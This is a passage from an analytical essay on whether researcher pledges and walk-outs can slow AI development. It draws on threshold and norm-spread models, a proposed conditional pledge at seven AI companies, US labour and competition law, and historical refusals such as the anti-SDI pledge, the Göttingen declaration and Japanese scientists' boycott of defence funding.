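The second experiment resembles the case Glover worried about, because the total number of jobs was fixed. In the labour-market model this is a d of zero, so refusing changes who does the work and what it pays, but not how much of it gets done. Workers could also give up some of their pay to make the immoral job less harmful, so someone who cared only about results had a reason to take it. Morally motivated participants were still reluctant to take it. Schneider and colleagues conclude that they wanted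 to avoid being involved, whatever the effect. Their behaviour is close to the Solzhenitsyn principle, and suggests that people may sign a pledge in large numbers even where it cannot slow the work.

Refusals of this kind change who is on the staff as well as how many. A laboratory might have 100 people, 30 of them especially cautious. If 20 of the cautious ones leave and higher pay brings in 13 people who are not especially cautious, the staff shrinks by 7 percent, but the cautious share falls from 30 percent to about 11 percent. Fewer people remain who would insist on another safety test or report a concealed accident. A pledge could therefore slow a technology slightly but make it more dangerous when it arrives.

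The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that the remaining staff will necessarily behave worse. People hired for immoral work chose to reduce its harm more often than people hired for beneficial work chose to increase its benefit. The researchers had not expected this, and one tentative explanation is that higher pay made a good deed easier to afford. Real employers rarely let staff buy a reduction in harm at a known price, so the result may not apply to a weapons laboratory.

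Staying to restrain the work has drawbacks too. A cautious engineer who stays usually helps build the technology, and needs some influence over managers to make it safer. Glover considered a scientist who takes a weapons job to do it slowly, and thought the scientist would find it hard to keep the constant deceit out of the rest of his life. Staff at AI companies disagreed in 2026 about whether cautious people should leave or stay.

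### Replacement by machines

An employer can also replace people with machines. This has gone furthest in AI research, where the product can do part of the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its November report, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

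METR warned that the estimate might hold only for well-specified tasks, which software can grade, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Since progress only doubled, they were probably overestimating their productivity, or something other than their work was holding progress back.

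People were still necessary. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, and METR concluded that AI alone could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

As long as that remains true, faster research does not by itself weaken a refusal. If AI makes every researcher three times as productive, losing a fifth of them reduces output by the same proportion as before. But the delay is shorter in calendar time. At double the pace, a project that once took 12 months takes six, so an 8 percent loss of output adds about two weeks instead of a month.

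A researcher's refusal no longer slows the work once AI can do the same job. In the labour-market model, a machine that does the work at a fixed cost makes s enormous, because the company can run as many copies as it has chips for and never has to raise pay to attract people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the approach to this point by dividing research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. The human-only share shrinks as AI improves, but because the tasks complement one another, a shortage of people for the remaining ones would hold back the whole project.

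If a company had automated most of its research, the few researchers doing the rest could have great bargaining power until their work was automated too. But the company would need only a few willing people to replace them, much as a prison needs only a few to carry out an execution, and it could reassign staff whose tasks it had automated. Those staff might not be able to do the remaining work if it was highly specialised.

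In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked under what conditions AI progress could keep accelerating without more human labour or computing power. They calculated that this would require each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9 percent and rising. If they are right, sustained acceleration as of September 2026 still depended on adding people or chips. METR later reported no clear evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

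Forecasts of when researchers will become unnecessary differ by years. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR described a simple model, listed in METR's *Notes*, that predicted 99 percent automation of AI research and development in about 2032. After the November report, Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research might be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Kwa's forecast leaves researchers about five more years in which a refusal could slow the work, and Todd's leaves about one. On either forecast, a promise to stop work once AI becomes dangerous is risky, because the company may no longer need the signers by then. Stopping earlier would withhold more work, but fewer colleagues may be worried enough to join.

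## How can a pledge gather enough signers to matter?

A researcher who wants AI development to pause may have good reason not to be the first to sign a pledge. Suppose a company has 1,000 equally productive researchers and spends as much on them as on computing power, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the two. If one researcher stops working for a year, the company loses about four hours of progress, while the researcher loses a year's salary and perhaps the job.

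*Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* describes an experiment on a similar problem. Players earned 100 points for following the current norm, while a player who was alone in switching to the alternative earned 20. The group's norm changed only if enough players switched, and the experimenters varied the number required.

Some people who hold back from signing a pledge would gladly sign if enough others did. Others would rather leave the sacrifice to their colleagues, since everyone benefits from a pause whether or not they gave up pay for it. Knowing that many others will sign reassures people who fear acting alone, but it gives people who hope to benefit from others' sacrifice no reason to sign.

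### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. In one of his examples, a strike, he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it, because being one of only a few strikers is risky.

He imagined 100 people milling around in a square. One has a threshold of 0, another 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and those two bring in the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there.

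The two crowds are almost identical, although newspapers would describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. A pledge that attracts one signature may likewise have come close to attracting 100. Surveys of researchers' average level of worry are therefore a poor guide to how many would sign.

Granovetter's general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower. If the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about four people join when the standard deviation is 12, but almost everyone joins when it is 13. The wider spread means slightly more people have very low thresholds, and their joining early leads others to join.

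Real groups may be less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to the exact thresholds. In the altered crowd, for example, someone with a threshold of 2 might join a single rioter on impulse, and the riot would then spread as before.

### How norms spread

A pledge may also attract signers by changing what their profession considers acceptable. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the spread of norms among states into three stages. Campaigners first persuade some governments to adopt a norm. After a tipping point, others follow because they feel pressure to conform or want legitimacy and esteem. Eventually people take the norm for granted.

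A norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took more than 80 years, from 1848 to 1930, to reach 20 states, and about 48 more adopted it in the next 20 years. Support for the ban on anti-personnel land mines grew much faster, from 60 states in May 1997 to 124 that December.

A norm's success depends on which states adopt it as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink called a state critical if the norm could not achieve its purpose without that state's support. France and Britain produced land mines, so their support mattered more than that of a country that neither made nor used them. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty banning mines. A similar refusal would do more to undermine a pause in AI development, because a ban on mines saves lives even if one producer stays out, whereas a pause delays little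 if the leading company carries on.

*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how large a minority has to be to overturn a convention. The researchers put 194 people into 10 online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

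In the five groups with less than 25 percent confederates, an average of only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 percent confederates, at least 72 percent of members adopted it. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and most members adopted the new name only in the group with the extra one.

Centola and colleagues' result does not show that a quarter of researchers could bring about a halt. They warned that they did not expect 25 percent to be a universal figure. Their players also wanted to match each other, so switching became profitable once enough people used the new name, whereas a researcher who joins a walk-out loses pay even if everybody joins. The confederates had instructions never to give in, but real campaigners have mortgages to pay and may give in.

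The experiment suggests why campaigns might stop too soon. In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola said that a group just below the threshold sees little effect and can't tell how close it is, so its members often give up.

### A conditional pledge for AI researchers

A conditional pledge could get everyone in Granovetter's altered crowd to act. Nobody there will join a single rioter, but the person with threshold 0 and the two people with threshold 2 would act as a group of three. If each promises to act once three people have promised, all three act, and everyone else follows. Project Free Our Knowledge already lets academics make similar pledges to adopt new research practices. The pledges stay anonymous and inactive until support reaches a set level.

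*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, applied the idea to seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It was partly inspired by the biologists' halt to work on mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each signer would promise to stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every company signed. The proposal does not specify K or N.

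Organisers would first survey researchers to find out whether any version of the pledge appealed to them. If one did, they would build a secure website where signers gave their real names and proved where they worked. The site would keep the names secret but publish the number of signers at each company, under labels such as "Org. A". Once every company had N signers, the site would publish the names and the walk-out would begin. Signers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research.

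The larger N is, the more the walk-out would slow the work. At the company with 1,000 researchers, a six-month walk-out by 100 of them would delay progress by about nine days, assuming the company could not replace them. A walk-out by 500 would delay it by nearly eight weeks. A small N is easier to reach, but a small walk-out would have to work mainly by attracting public and government attention.

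The proposer thought the tallies might do this even if the walk-out never happened, because signers would show they were willing to make a sacrifice. But signing requires little sacrifice while the tally is far below N, so an early tally may include many people who would not walk out. The proposer also argued that a failed pledge would strengthen the case for regulation by showing that researchers were reluctant to act. But an official could just as easily conclude from a low tally that researchers were not very worried.

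### The chance that every company reaches N

Requiring N signers at every company reassures people who fear handing the lead to a rival, but it makes the walk-out much less likely. If each of seven companies has a 70 percent chance of reaching N, and these chances are independent, the probability that all seven succeed is 0.7^7, or about 8 percent. With five companies, it is about 17 percent. For all seven to have an even chance of succeeding, each would need about a 91 percent chance of reaching N.

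The chances are probably not independent, since researchers at different companies read the same news and know each other. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a serious accident, and each company's chance of reaching N is 95 percent if the accident happens and 45 percent if it doesn't. Each company's overall chance is still 70 percent, but the chance that all seven succeed rises to 35 percent. If the companies always succeeded or failed together, it would be 70 percent. A pledge might therefore attract few signers for years and then get enough within weeks of an accident.

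Correlation helps much less if some companies are very unlikely to reach N. If five companies each have an independent 90 percent chance, all five succeed 59 percent of the time. Adding two companies with a 10 percent chance each reduces the chance that all seven succeed to 0.6 percent. Dropping the two Chinese companies would make the walk-out more likely, but those companies could use the time to catch up. One commenter on the proposal estimated that the developers they considered untrustworthy were only two to five months behind the leader. If so, a year-long halt that left those developers out would delay the technology by five months at most.

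### Secrecy, visas and keeping the promise

The website would have to confirm where signers worked without alerting their employers. A confirmation sent to a work email address passes through the employer's systems, and the proposer doubted that any way of checking such an address was risk-free. With weaker checks, outsiders could use false signatures to inflate the tallies or trigger the walk-out. A leak would expose the signers before there were enough of them to protect one another.

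Immigrants have more to lose than most. About two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, mostly in China and India, according to a survey cited in the proposal. Some are now citizens or permanent residents, but those on an H-1B work visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. Federal immigration rules allow H-1B workers to strike without losing their status, so the danger is dismissal.

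Staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek might face scrutiny from their government and consequences worse than losing a job. They also have fewer precedents for this kind of collective action. The pledge needs N signers at each company, so their employers or the Chinese government could block the walk-out everywhere by frightening the staff of just one.

Signers might also change their minds. The proposer wanted to let them withdraw if their circumstances changed, and some would probably do so as the tally approached N and the walk-out became likely. If one signer in ten stayed at work, about 112 people at a company would have to sign before 100 could be expected to leave. Those who left might return if they discovered that fewer than N had joined them. Publishing the names would put some pressure on people to keep their word, but the proposal includes no penalty for breaking it.

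### What US law allows workers to do together

Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, most private-sector employees may act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union, and their employer may not punish them for it. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

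Researchers who walked out to protect the public would have a weaker case. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Court accepted that employees may campaign on matters beyond their workplace, but said the protection ends when the link to their interests as employees becomes too remote. The Act would more likely protect a walk-out over plans to automate the researchers' own jobs than one over human extinction, even if both had the same effect on the company.

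Employees who stay at work but refuse some of their duties generally lose the Act's protection, so coming in to do only safety research, apparently the mildest option in the proposal, could be legally riskier than walking out. The Act also excludes supervisors and managers, which may leave out many senior researchers. Even in a protected strike, an employer may permanently replace strikers unless they are protesting against its violations of labour law.

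These rules may become less favourable to workers. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, again has enough members to decide cases, and its Republican majority may reconsider several precedents, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*. The Act also does not protect Google DeepMind's staff in London or researchers in China.

US competition law gives employees more freedom to act together than it gives their employers. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce". In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that competition law does not apply to a union acting in its own interest without combining with non-labour groups. Staff at several AI companies could therefore probably agree to refuse the same work, though few cases have tested whether this exemption covers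 non-union researchers at rival firms.

Workers who strike for political reasons can still be protected against court orders to stop. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American dockworkers refused to load cargo bound for the Soviet Union. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1982), the Supreme Court treated the refusal as a labour dispute, so a federal law against strike injunctions applied. In another case that year, the Court ruled that the same boycott was an illegal attempt to pressure businesses outside the dispute, so the union could still be sued for damages.

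Workers can lose the exemption from competition law by acting together with employers. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), New York's electrical workers had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere, and the Court held that competition law applied to the union. If two chief executives encouraged their staff to strike so that neither company had to compete, a court might treat the strikes as an agreement between the companies.

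Self-employed people are also at risk. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court ruled against a boycott by private lawyers in Washington who refused to defend poor clients until the city paid them more. A consultant who joined a walk-out from an AI company might not have the protection that its employees had, although the consultant, unlike the lawyers, would not be seeking higher pay.

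### Agreements between companies

Companies that agree to slow down together face a much greater legal risk. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to pace their development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, backed him the same day. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could regard such an agreement as a restriction on output. An agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output is illegal, however good the companies' reasons are. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, a court weighs its benefits to competition against its harms.

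The law firm Holland & Knight cites a 1978 Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which later supported licences for software engineers. The society's code of ethics had forbidden members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court rejected this defence. The firm considers it legally safer for companies to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable.

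*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued them within a week of Amodei's essay. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, but claim that an agreement to do so gives customers less for their money. As evidence that the companies had begun to coordinate earlier, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies mentioned the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Plaintiffs may therefore use employees' joint statements against their employers, even if the employees asked only for government action.

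Competition lawyers disagree about whether a joint slowdown is illegal. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the companies had hurt their case by talking about slowing down instead of developing safety procedures together. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that preventing a catastrophe increases output and promotes competition.

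According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a special exemption, but many wanted the authorities to give guidance, for instance by reviewing a proposed agreement in advance.

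Legal permission alone would not make companies keep an agreement. On 29 September the heads of six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for safety controls and outside audits, but has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models the race between the companies, concludes that a voluntary pledge to limit speed would not hold either.

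## What happened when scientists refused weapons research?

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His speech led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called Star Wars, a research programme for a shield against Soviet missiles with some of its weapons in space. From 1985, thousands of university scientists pledged not to accept SDI money. Each pledge took effect as soon as a scientist signed it, regardless of how many others had signed, unlike the conditional pledge proposed for AI researchers in 2026.

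### The pledge against Star Wars

According to Physics Today, the Cornell campaign began in May 1985, when David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, started urging colleagues to refuse SDI grants. Physicists at the University of Illinois started a similar petition at about the same time, and the organisers later merged the two.

Signers of the pledge reproduced by the American Physical Society called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that participants would lend their university's name to a scientifically dubious programme when its backers wanted prestigious institutions to help win over Congress. They hoped to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting it. John Kogut, an Illinois physicist who helped design the petition drive, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists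 lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'* that slowing SDI's growth would give Congress time to reassess it, after which he expected the programme to fail.

The promise was easier to interpret than the Student Pugwash pledge, because a scientist could tell from the sponsor's name whether a grant was allowed. It was also narrow, since a signer could study the same lasers with Air Force money and still keep the promise.

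By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physicists at 12 of them had signed it, according to The Harvard Crimson (1985). The following May the organisers announced signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students (Physics Today, *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*). Kogut later gave a total of nearly 7,000 people in more than 110 departments in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. They included 21 Nobel laureates and nearly 60 percent of the combined faculty of the top 20 physics departments. More than 500 British scientists made a similar pledge, according to The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*.

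Signing could mean losing research money. Peter Meyers, an assistant professor of physics, said in *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* that the money "these days" was in the military, with a huge chunk of it in SDI. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, had told senators in July 1985 that he was not keen to see Pentagon money go to outspoken opponents of the department's aims, even for basic research. Signers therefore had reason to worry about their other military grants. But physicists who had never meant to apply to SDI gave up much less, and the signature counts do not separate them from those who would have applied.

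### Did the programme lose anyone it needed?

James Ionson, who directed science and technology research at the SDI office, said the pledge would have no effect "whatsoever" because the vast majority of signers worked in unrelated fields. Colonel Leon DeLorme, the office's spokesman, said scientists had submitted 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research since the start of 1986, and the office could fund only 10 percent of them. The Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reports both claims and quotes Gronlund, who conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

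Ionson had an obvious interest in making the pledge look harmless, but he was probably right about many signers. Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, for example, was an astrophysicist known for his work on stars. Computer scientists are a clearer exception, since the shield would have needed enormous amounts of reliable software. Eight members of Berkeley's computer science division, including Richard Karp, signed their own refusal, reproduced in Thompson, Lawler and colleagues' *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*.

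DeLorme's claim is stronger evidence against the idea that the pledge withheld labour. If he was right, the office had ten proposals for every one it could fund. Even if the pledge had kept away half the scientists who would otherwise have applied, the office could still have awarded every grant without offering anyone more money, though it would have had less choice and might have lost some of the best applicants. His figure may be too high, however. A recruiting drive in the spring of 1985 had already brought in some 3,000 inquiries, and if he was counting those, many of the people who inquired may never have written a proposal.

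### What other physicists thought

People who sign a petition may not represent their profession. To find out what physicists in general thought, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a leading critic of SDI, hired a polling firm to telephone 549 of them, chosen at random from the APS directory. Physics Today gave the results:

| Question | Critical of SDI | Favourable to SDI |
|---|---|---|
| Is SDI a step in the right direction? | 54% | 29% |
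| Should the United States deploy it? | 62% | 23% |
| Should the United States test it? | 49% | 43% |
| Should basic laboratory research continue? | 21% | 77% |

The physicists also expected, by 83 to 11 percent, that the Soviet Union would find effective countermeasures even if the system worked against existing weapons. A poll of this size has a sampling error of about four percentage points, so the majorities against SDI and against deployment are clear, but the result on testing is close.

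The pledge's organisers could fairly claim that most physicists disliked the programme. But more than three quarters of physicists wanted the laboratory research to continue, and the office was asking universities to do that research. A physicist could consistently refuse the money and still want somebody else to do the work, but a boycott could hardly slow the programme if the people who joined it felt that way.

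Some opponents of SDI also disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina, an MIT professor who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency in the early 1960s, wrote in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* that he was deeply concerned about SDI's goals. But he urged extreme caution about pressing colleagues over what research to do and whose money to accept. Academics constantly judge each other's work, and he thought it would damage universities if they began to judge which causes were just.

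This is a serious objection, because the same pressure from colleagues would make a pledge work as a norm. An assistant professor might sign to please the people who will vote on tenure. Secret signatures would relieve that pressure, but they would also remove much of the reason to keep the promise. However, researchers at universities already faced pressure before the boycott. Hicks's remark to the senators suggests that the Pentagon, too, could punish researchers for their political opinions, and it had far more money to withhold.

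*Against research?*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, objected that scientists could reasonably refuse to build a killer weapon, but that SDI was a non-nuclear shield. Kogut replied in effect that a country with such a shield might be tempted to strike first or provoke its enemy into doing so. Physicists know better than most people whether a laser can destroy a missile, but they have no special authority on how the Soviet leadership would react to a missile shield.

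### How much of the 1987 budget cut was due to the pledge?

The Pentagon asked for $4.8 billion for SDI in 1987, and Congress cut this to $3.5 billion, according to Scribner, in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*. This 27 percent cut came in the year when the pledge had its greatest publicity. But Congress had cut the previous year's request by nearly as much, from $4.17 billion to roughly $3.1 billion, or 26 percent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun*. Congress settled most of that earlier budget in 1985, when the pledge was only a few months old.

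The earlier 26 percent cut is a rough baseline. At that rate, the Pentagon would have received about $3.6 billion, so less than $0.1 billion of the 1987 cut would need a new explanation. That amount could be larger, because the Pentagon's $4.8 billion was part of a $5.4 billion request that also covered the Energy Department. If Scribner's $3.5 billion includes both departments, Congress cut 35 percent, about $0.5 billion more than it would have cut at the earlier rate.

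Even this amount had several causes besides the pledge. Congress had just passed the Gramm-Rudman law to reduce the deficit, the space shuttle Challenger had exploded in January 1986, and the Soviet Union was offering to reduce its offensive weapons in return for limits on SDI. Scribner also cited the programme's declining technical credibility and anger in Congress over the administration's new interpretation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The 48 senators who wanted a smaller budget included Orrin Hatch, a conservative Republican who is unlikely to have been influenced by physicists at Cornell.

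Scientists contributed to the doubts about whether the shield would work, and the pledge publicised those doubts. But many scientists made the same criticisms without refusing money, so Congress would have heard them anyway. The pledge probably explains a small part of the cut and may explain none of it. Even after the cut, SDI received more than the year before, so the signers at most helped slow its growth.

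The programme never produced the shield Reagan had described. The Clinton administration renamed it in 1993 and refocused it on defence against shorter-range missiles. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the lasers and particle beams were still far from ready.

### The Göttingen Eighteen

West German scientists had made a similar promise in 1957, although their country had no nuclear weapons programme. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government wanted tactical nuclear weapons for the new West German army, and that April he described them as little more than a development of artillery. A week later, 18 leading nuclear scientists published a declaration from Göttingen. They included Otto Hahn, Max Born, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Several of the 18 had worked on Germany's uranium project during the war.

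The declaration explained that a single tactical weapon could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. It urged West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind, and the signers refused to take any part in making, testing or using them. They still wanted to develop nuclear power for peaceful purposes, so they did not have to leave their field.

Adenauer had already promised his allies in 1954 that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons on its territory. After meeting some of the signers, his government repeated the promise and concluded that it had no reason to ask for their help. The United States was to supply the army's nuclear weapons and did not need German physicists to build them.

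The declaration started a national debate, and in 1958 trade unions, churches and the opposition Social Democrats joined a large campaign against nuclear arms. But Adenauer's party had won an absolute majority in September 1957, and in March 1958 parliament approved the policy the scientists had opposed, voting to equip the army with weapons that could carry American warheads.

Their refusal might have mattered more in a project that few people knew about. In 1957 and 1958 the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, secretly negotiated with France and Italy about developing nuclear weapons together, which could have created work for German physicists. Charles de Gaulle ended the talks after taking power in France, so nobody found out whether the 18 would have kept their promise or others would have taken their places. West Germany never built a bomb, but its dependence on American protection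 and its promises to its allies explain this at least as well as the declaration does.

### Japan's long refusal

Japanese scientists kept up their refusal for much longer. The Science Council of Japan, which represents about 840,000 researchers, declared in 1950 that the country's scientists would never do military research, because many had helped the government in the Second World War. It renewed the promise in 1967, after news that the US military had helped pay for an international physics conference in Japan, according to The Japan Times (2017).

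In 2015 the defence ministry began to offer grants for basic research that might lead to military equipment. The Science Council of Japan responded in March 2017 with its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017), which affirmed both earlier declarations. The council objected that ministry officials, instead of outside experts, would oversee the research in progress, and it worried about secrecy. It did not forbid anyone to apply, but asked each university to set up its own procedure for reviewing such proposals and left the decision to the universities.

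The defence ministry's summary of the fund, *安全保障技術研究推進制度の概要*, gives applications and awards up to 2025. The 2026 figures come from *日本"军事研究"资助应征数激增* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that relays reporting by the Japanese news agency Kyodo.

| Year | Budget (¥ billion) | University applications | Other applications | Awards to universities | All awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
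| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 51 | 4 | 9 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 21 | 5 | 10 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 82 | 0 | 14 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 111 | 2 | 21 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 91 | 1 | 24 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 159 | 8 | 25 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 217 | 20 | 49 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 269 | 30 | 47 |

University applications had already fallen by more than half in 2016, before the council's statement, so the statement could not have caused that drop. Companies and public institutes also applied less often that year, perhaps because the ministry had turned down 100 of the first 109 applications.

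The figures for 2017 are better evidence of an effect. The ministry opened that year's call five days after the statement, with about 18 times as much money as the year before. Applications from companies and public institutes nearly quadrupled, while those from universities fell by one. Some of the new money was for large projects of up to ¥2 billion, which suited companies better. But *平成２９年度安全保障技術研究推進制度 応募概要*, the ministry's breakdown for that year, shows that applications from companies and institutes for small projects alone tripled, from 21 to 65. At the same rate of growth, universities would have sent in about 70 applications for small projects, but they sent in 21.

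The council's long opposition and the public argument about the fund probably account for much of this gap, although nobody can separate the statement's effect from that of the earlier debate. University applications stayed between 9 and 12 a year from 2018 to 2022, with roughly ¥10 billion available each year. This result is more impressive than that of the SDI pledge because the researchers were passing up money they could have applied for.

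The refusal kept most universities out of the programme, but it did not stop the fund. The ministry found other researchers, who may or may not have been as good. It made more awards in 2017 than in 2016 and gave all of them to companies and public institutes. The figures count only the lead institution, so they miss any university scientist who joined a project led by another institution.

### Why Japanese universities came back

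Japanese universities' applications for defence research funding roughly doubled in 2023 and again in 2024, then nearly tripled in 2025. Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022, and drones and AI had made it harder to tell military from civilian research. The Science Council came to accept that completely separating the two was no longer realistic, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Đại học Nhật Bản đổ xô xin tài trợ quốc phòng*. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities 'cautiously commit' to defence research* (2026) attributes the universities' change to financial pressure as well as shifting attitudes.

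The ministry also made its money easier to accept. In 2025 it added grants for research that scientists direct themselves, which were closed to private companies and made up 29 of that year's 49 awards. The ministry now says that its staff do not interfere in the research and that scientists may publish their results freely, which answers two of the council's main objections. But the new grants cannot explain the earlier growth, and in 2026 they made up only 14 of the 47 awards.

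Eleven universities won awards for the first time in 2026, including Nagoya, Osaka and Keio. Medical research was the largest category, with 11 projects, so many of these scientists may not think of themselves as working on weapons. *軍民両用技術の研究盛んに* (2026), a column in the conservative newspaper Sekai Nippo, welcomed the rise as a victory for academic freedom, arguing that the council had made universities feel they must not take the money. The column's objection to this decades-old norm is the same one Ruina made to the SDI boycott.

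The government moved in the same direction in March 2026, when it adopted a five-year science plan that for the first time called for research with both civilian and military uses, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to promote R&D on military-civilian dual-use technology* (2026).

### Universities and weapons laboratories

Professors can refuse a military grant more easily than most people can refuse military work, because they choose their own projects and, if tenured, keep their salary when they turn down a sponsor. But because professors have this freedom, weapons programmes seldom depend on them. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) office pointed out that very little of the SDI's research was basic research, which is mostly what universities do.

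The people who were harder to replace worked at government laboratories and defence companies. They rarely controlled where their funding came from, and for some of them a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. A group of eminent scientists therefore wrote a letter for them to sign, which asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research without committing signers to refuse any work. By June 1986 more than 1,600 people had signed, many of them working on SDI. The two senators leading the campaign for a smaller budget presented the letter at a news conference they held.

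The letter was probably more useful to the senators than the pledge could have been. Its signers knew the work firsthand, including J. Carson Mark, a former head of nuclear weapons design at Los Alamos, and it supported a limit on spending that many senators already wanted. The signers also kept their jobs, so the programme lost none of its staff.

Japan's universities had more to withhold from the defence ministry, because it has no national research corporation of its own for long-term science. This helps explain why the ministry kept seeking their help after years of refusals. In the United States, MIT has run the Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre with strict security, away from its main campus since 1951. *研究の自由と透明性は保てるのか*, an article in the business magazine Toyo Keizai, compares the laboratory to the secure "off-campus" research centres that the Japanese government decided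 in July 2026 to set up by fiscal 2030. The author doubts that these centres would be good for Japanese science.

According to *日, 대학·국립연구기관에 방위전문연구소 신설...AI·우주 기초연구 강화*, a Korean account of a November report in the newspaper Nikkei, the ministry plans to select a few universities and national institutes in fiscal 2027 and give them laboratories and research posts. Scientists in these posts will depend on defence work for their jobs, like the laboratory staff who could not sign the SDI pledge without putting their jobs at risk. The plan could go ahead even if most universities refused, because the ministry would need only a few to accept.

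## Why did some biologists' moratoria hold and others fail?

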